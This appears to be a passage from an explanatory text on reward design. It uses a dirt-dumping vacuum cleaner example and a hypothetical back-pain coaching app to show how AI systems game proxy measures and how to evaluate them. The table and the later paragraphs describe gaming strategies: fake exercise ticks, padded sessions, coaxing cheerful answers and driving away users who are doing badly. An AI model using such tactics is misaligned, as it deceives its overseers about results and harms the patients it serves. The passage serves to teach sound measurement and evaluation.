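The vacuum cleaner example shows why one round may not be enough. Over ten steps, the dumping cleaner collects 5 units and the honest cleaner collects 2. A person prefers the honest one, so the method learns a penalty of, say, 0.8 for each dump. The dumping cleaner dumps five times, so it now scores 1, less than the honest cleaner's 2. But each dump still lets the cleaner collect another unit, which adds a net 0.2 to its score. A cleaner that first cleans both squares and then dumps three times scores 2.6, so training would find that policy next. The method needs a second comparison to raise the penalty above 1.

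The researchers tested their method on traffic control, pandemic restrictions, insulin treatment and a small gardening game. By the end, it matched or beat every alternative, including learning a reward from scratch, in all four. It usually needed far fewer comparisons, though its advantage in traffic control wasn't statistically significant. But the comparisons came from a program that knew the true reward and made some random errors. Real people can judge only what they see, and they may prefer the wrong outcomes. In the study of automated reward design, camera angles sometimes hid the outcome from the model judging it, and the researchers discovered this only by looking at the recordings themselves.

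### A coach for people with back pain

A hypothetical app coaches people with back pain by sending exercises and advice, playing short videos and answering questions. It is meant to help them do everyday things, such as lifting a shopping bag or sitting through a meal, with less difficulty. The company can easily get four measures from its records.

| Measure | How the coach could score without helping | What an honest high score leaves open |
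|---|---|---|
| Exercises ticked | Set one easy stretch that people tick without doing | Whether the exercises suit the person |
| Advice followed | Recommend the daily walk that people already take | Whether the advice changed anything |
| Time in the app | Add long introductions and prolong goodbyes | Whether a shorter session would have worked as well |
| Videos completed | Cut each video to ten seconds | Whether anyone did what the video showed |

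A designer can find most of this before training. For example, a coach that sends a ten-second video and suggests drinking a glass of water would score close to 100 percent on two of these measures. Scoring the exercises in all-or-nothing groups would make ticks harder to collect, but the coach's score would still depend on what the user reports.

A better measure is how well people function three months later, compared with a group that didn't have the coach. Suppose the company randomly gives the coaching app to 300 people and a leaflet to another 300, then scores everyone's ability to do everyday tasks from 0 to 100. Both groups start at 50. After three months, the app group averages 66 and the leaflet group 63. Without the leaflet group, the company might claim an improvement of 16 points, but the app's estimated effect is the 3-point difference between the groups.

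Even that difference could be due to chance. If individual scores have a standard deviation of 20, the standard error of the difference is 1.6 points. The company would need about 800 people in each group to reduce the standard error to 1 point.

The coach could also game this measure. If the test is a questionnaire, it could encourage people to give cheerful answers. It could drill the tasks on the test and neglect others, or tell people to rest and take painkillers just before the test. It could also drive away those who are doing badly. Suppose the app has no effect, and in each group 240 people would score 70 and the other 60 would score 40, for an average of 64. If half of the low scorers in the app group give up and skip the test, that group's average rises to 66.7, and the app seems to raise scores by 2.7 points.

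An examiner who doesn't know which group people were in would reduce the first problem. Following up everyone who started, as with learning gain, would remove the last. The company also needs a firm rule that applies however good the average result is. For example, the coach must send anyone who reports new numbness or loss of bladder control to urgent medical care.

The three-month result would be nearly useless as a training reward. A coach that sends three messages a day sends about 270 in that time, but each user produces only one noisy score at the end, which hardly shows which messages helped. The comparison group gives the average effect of the whole app, but can't show how a particular user would have done without it. If the company trained the coach on this score, it could no longer use the score as a held-out measure.

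The company could instead train on something quicker that is still close to the job, such as a weekly measure of how easily people get up from a chair, and keep the coach close to a programme that physiotherapists already use. It could then use the three-month test to decide whether to release the app. But if the company tests 20 equally good versions on 300 people each, the top scorer will beat the average by about 2 points through luck alone. To get a fair estimate for that version, the company would have to test it on new people and wait another three months.
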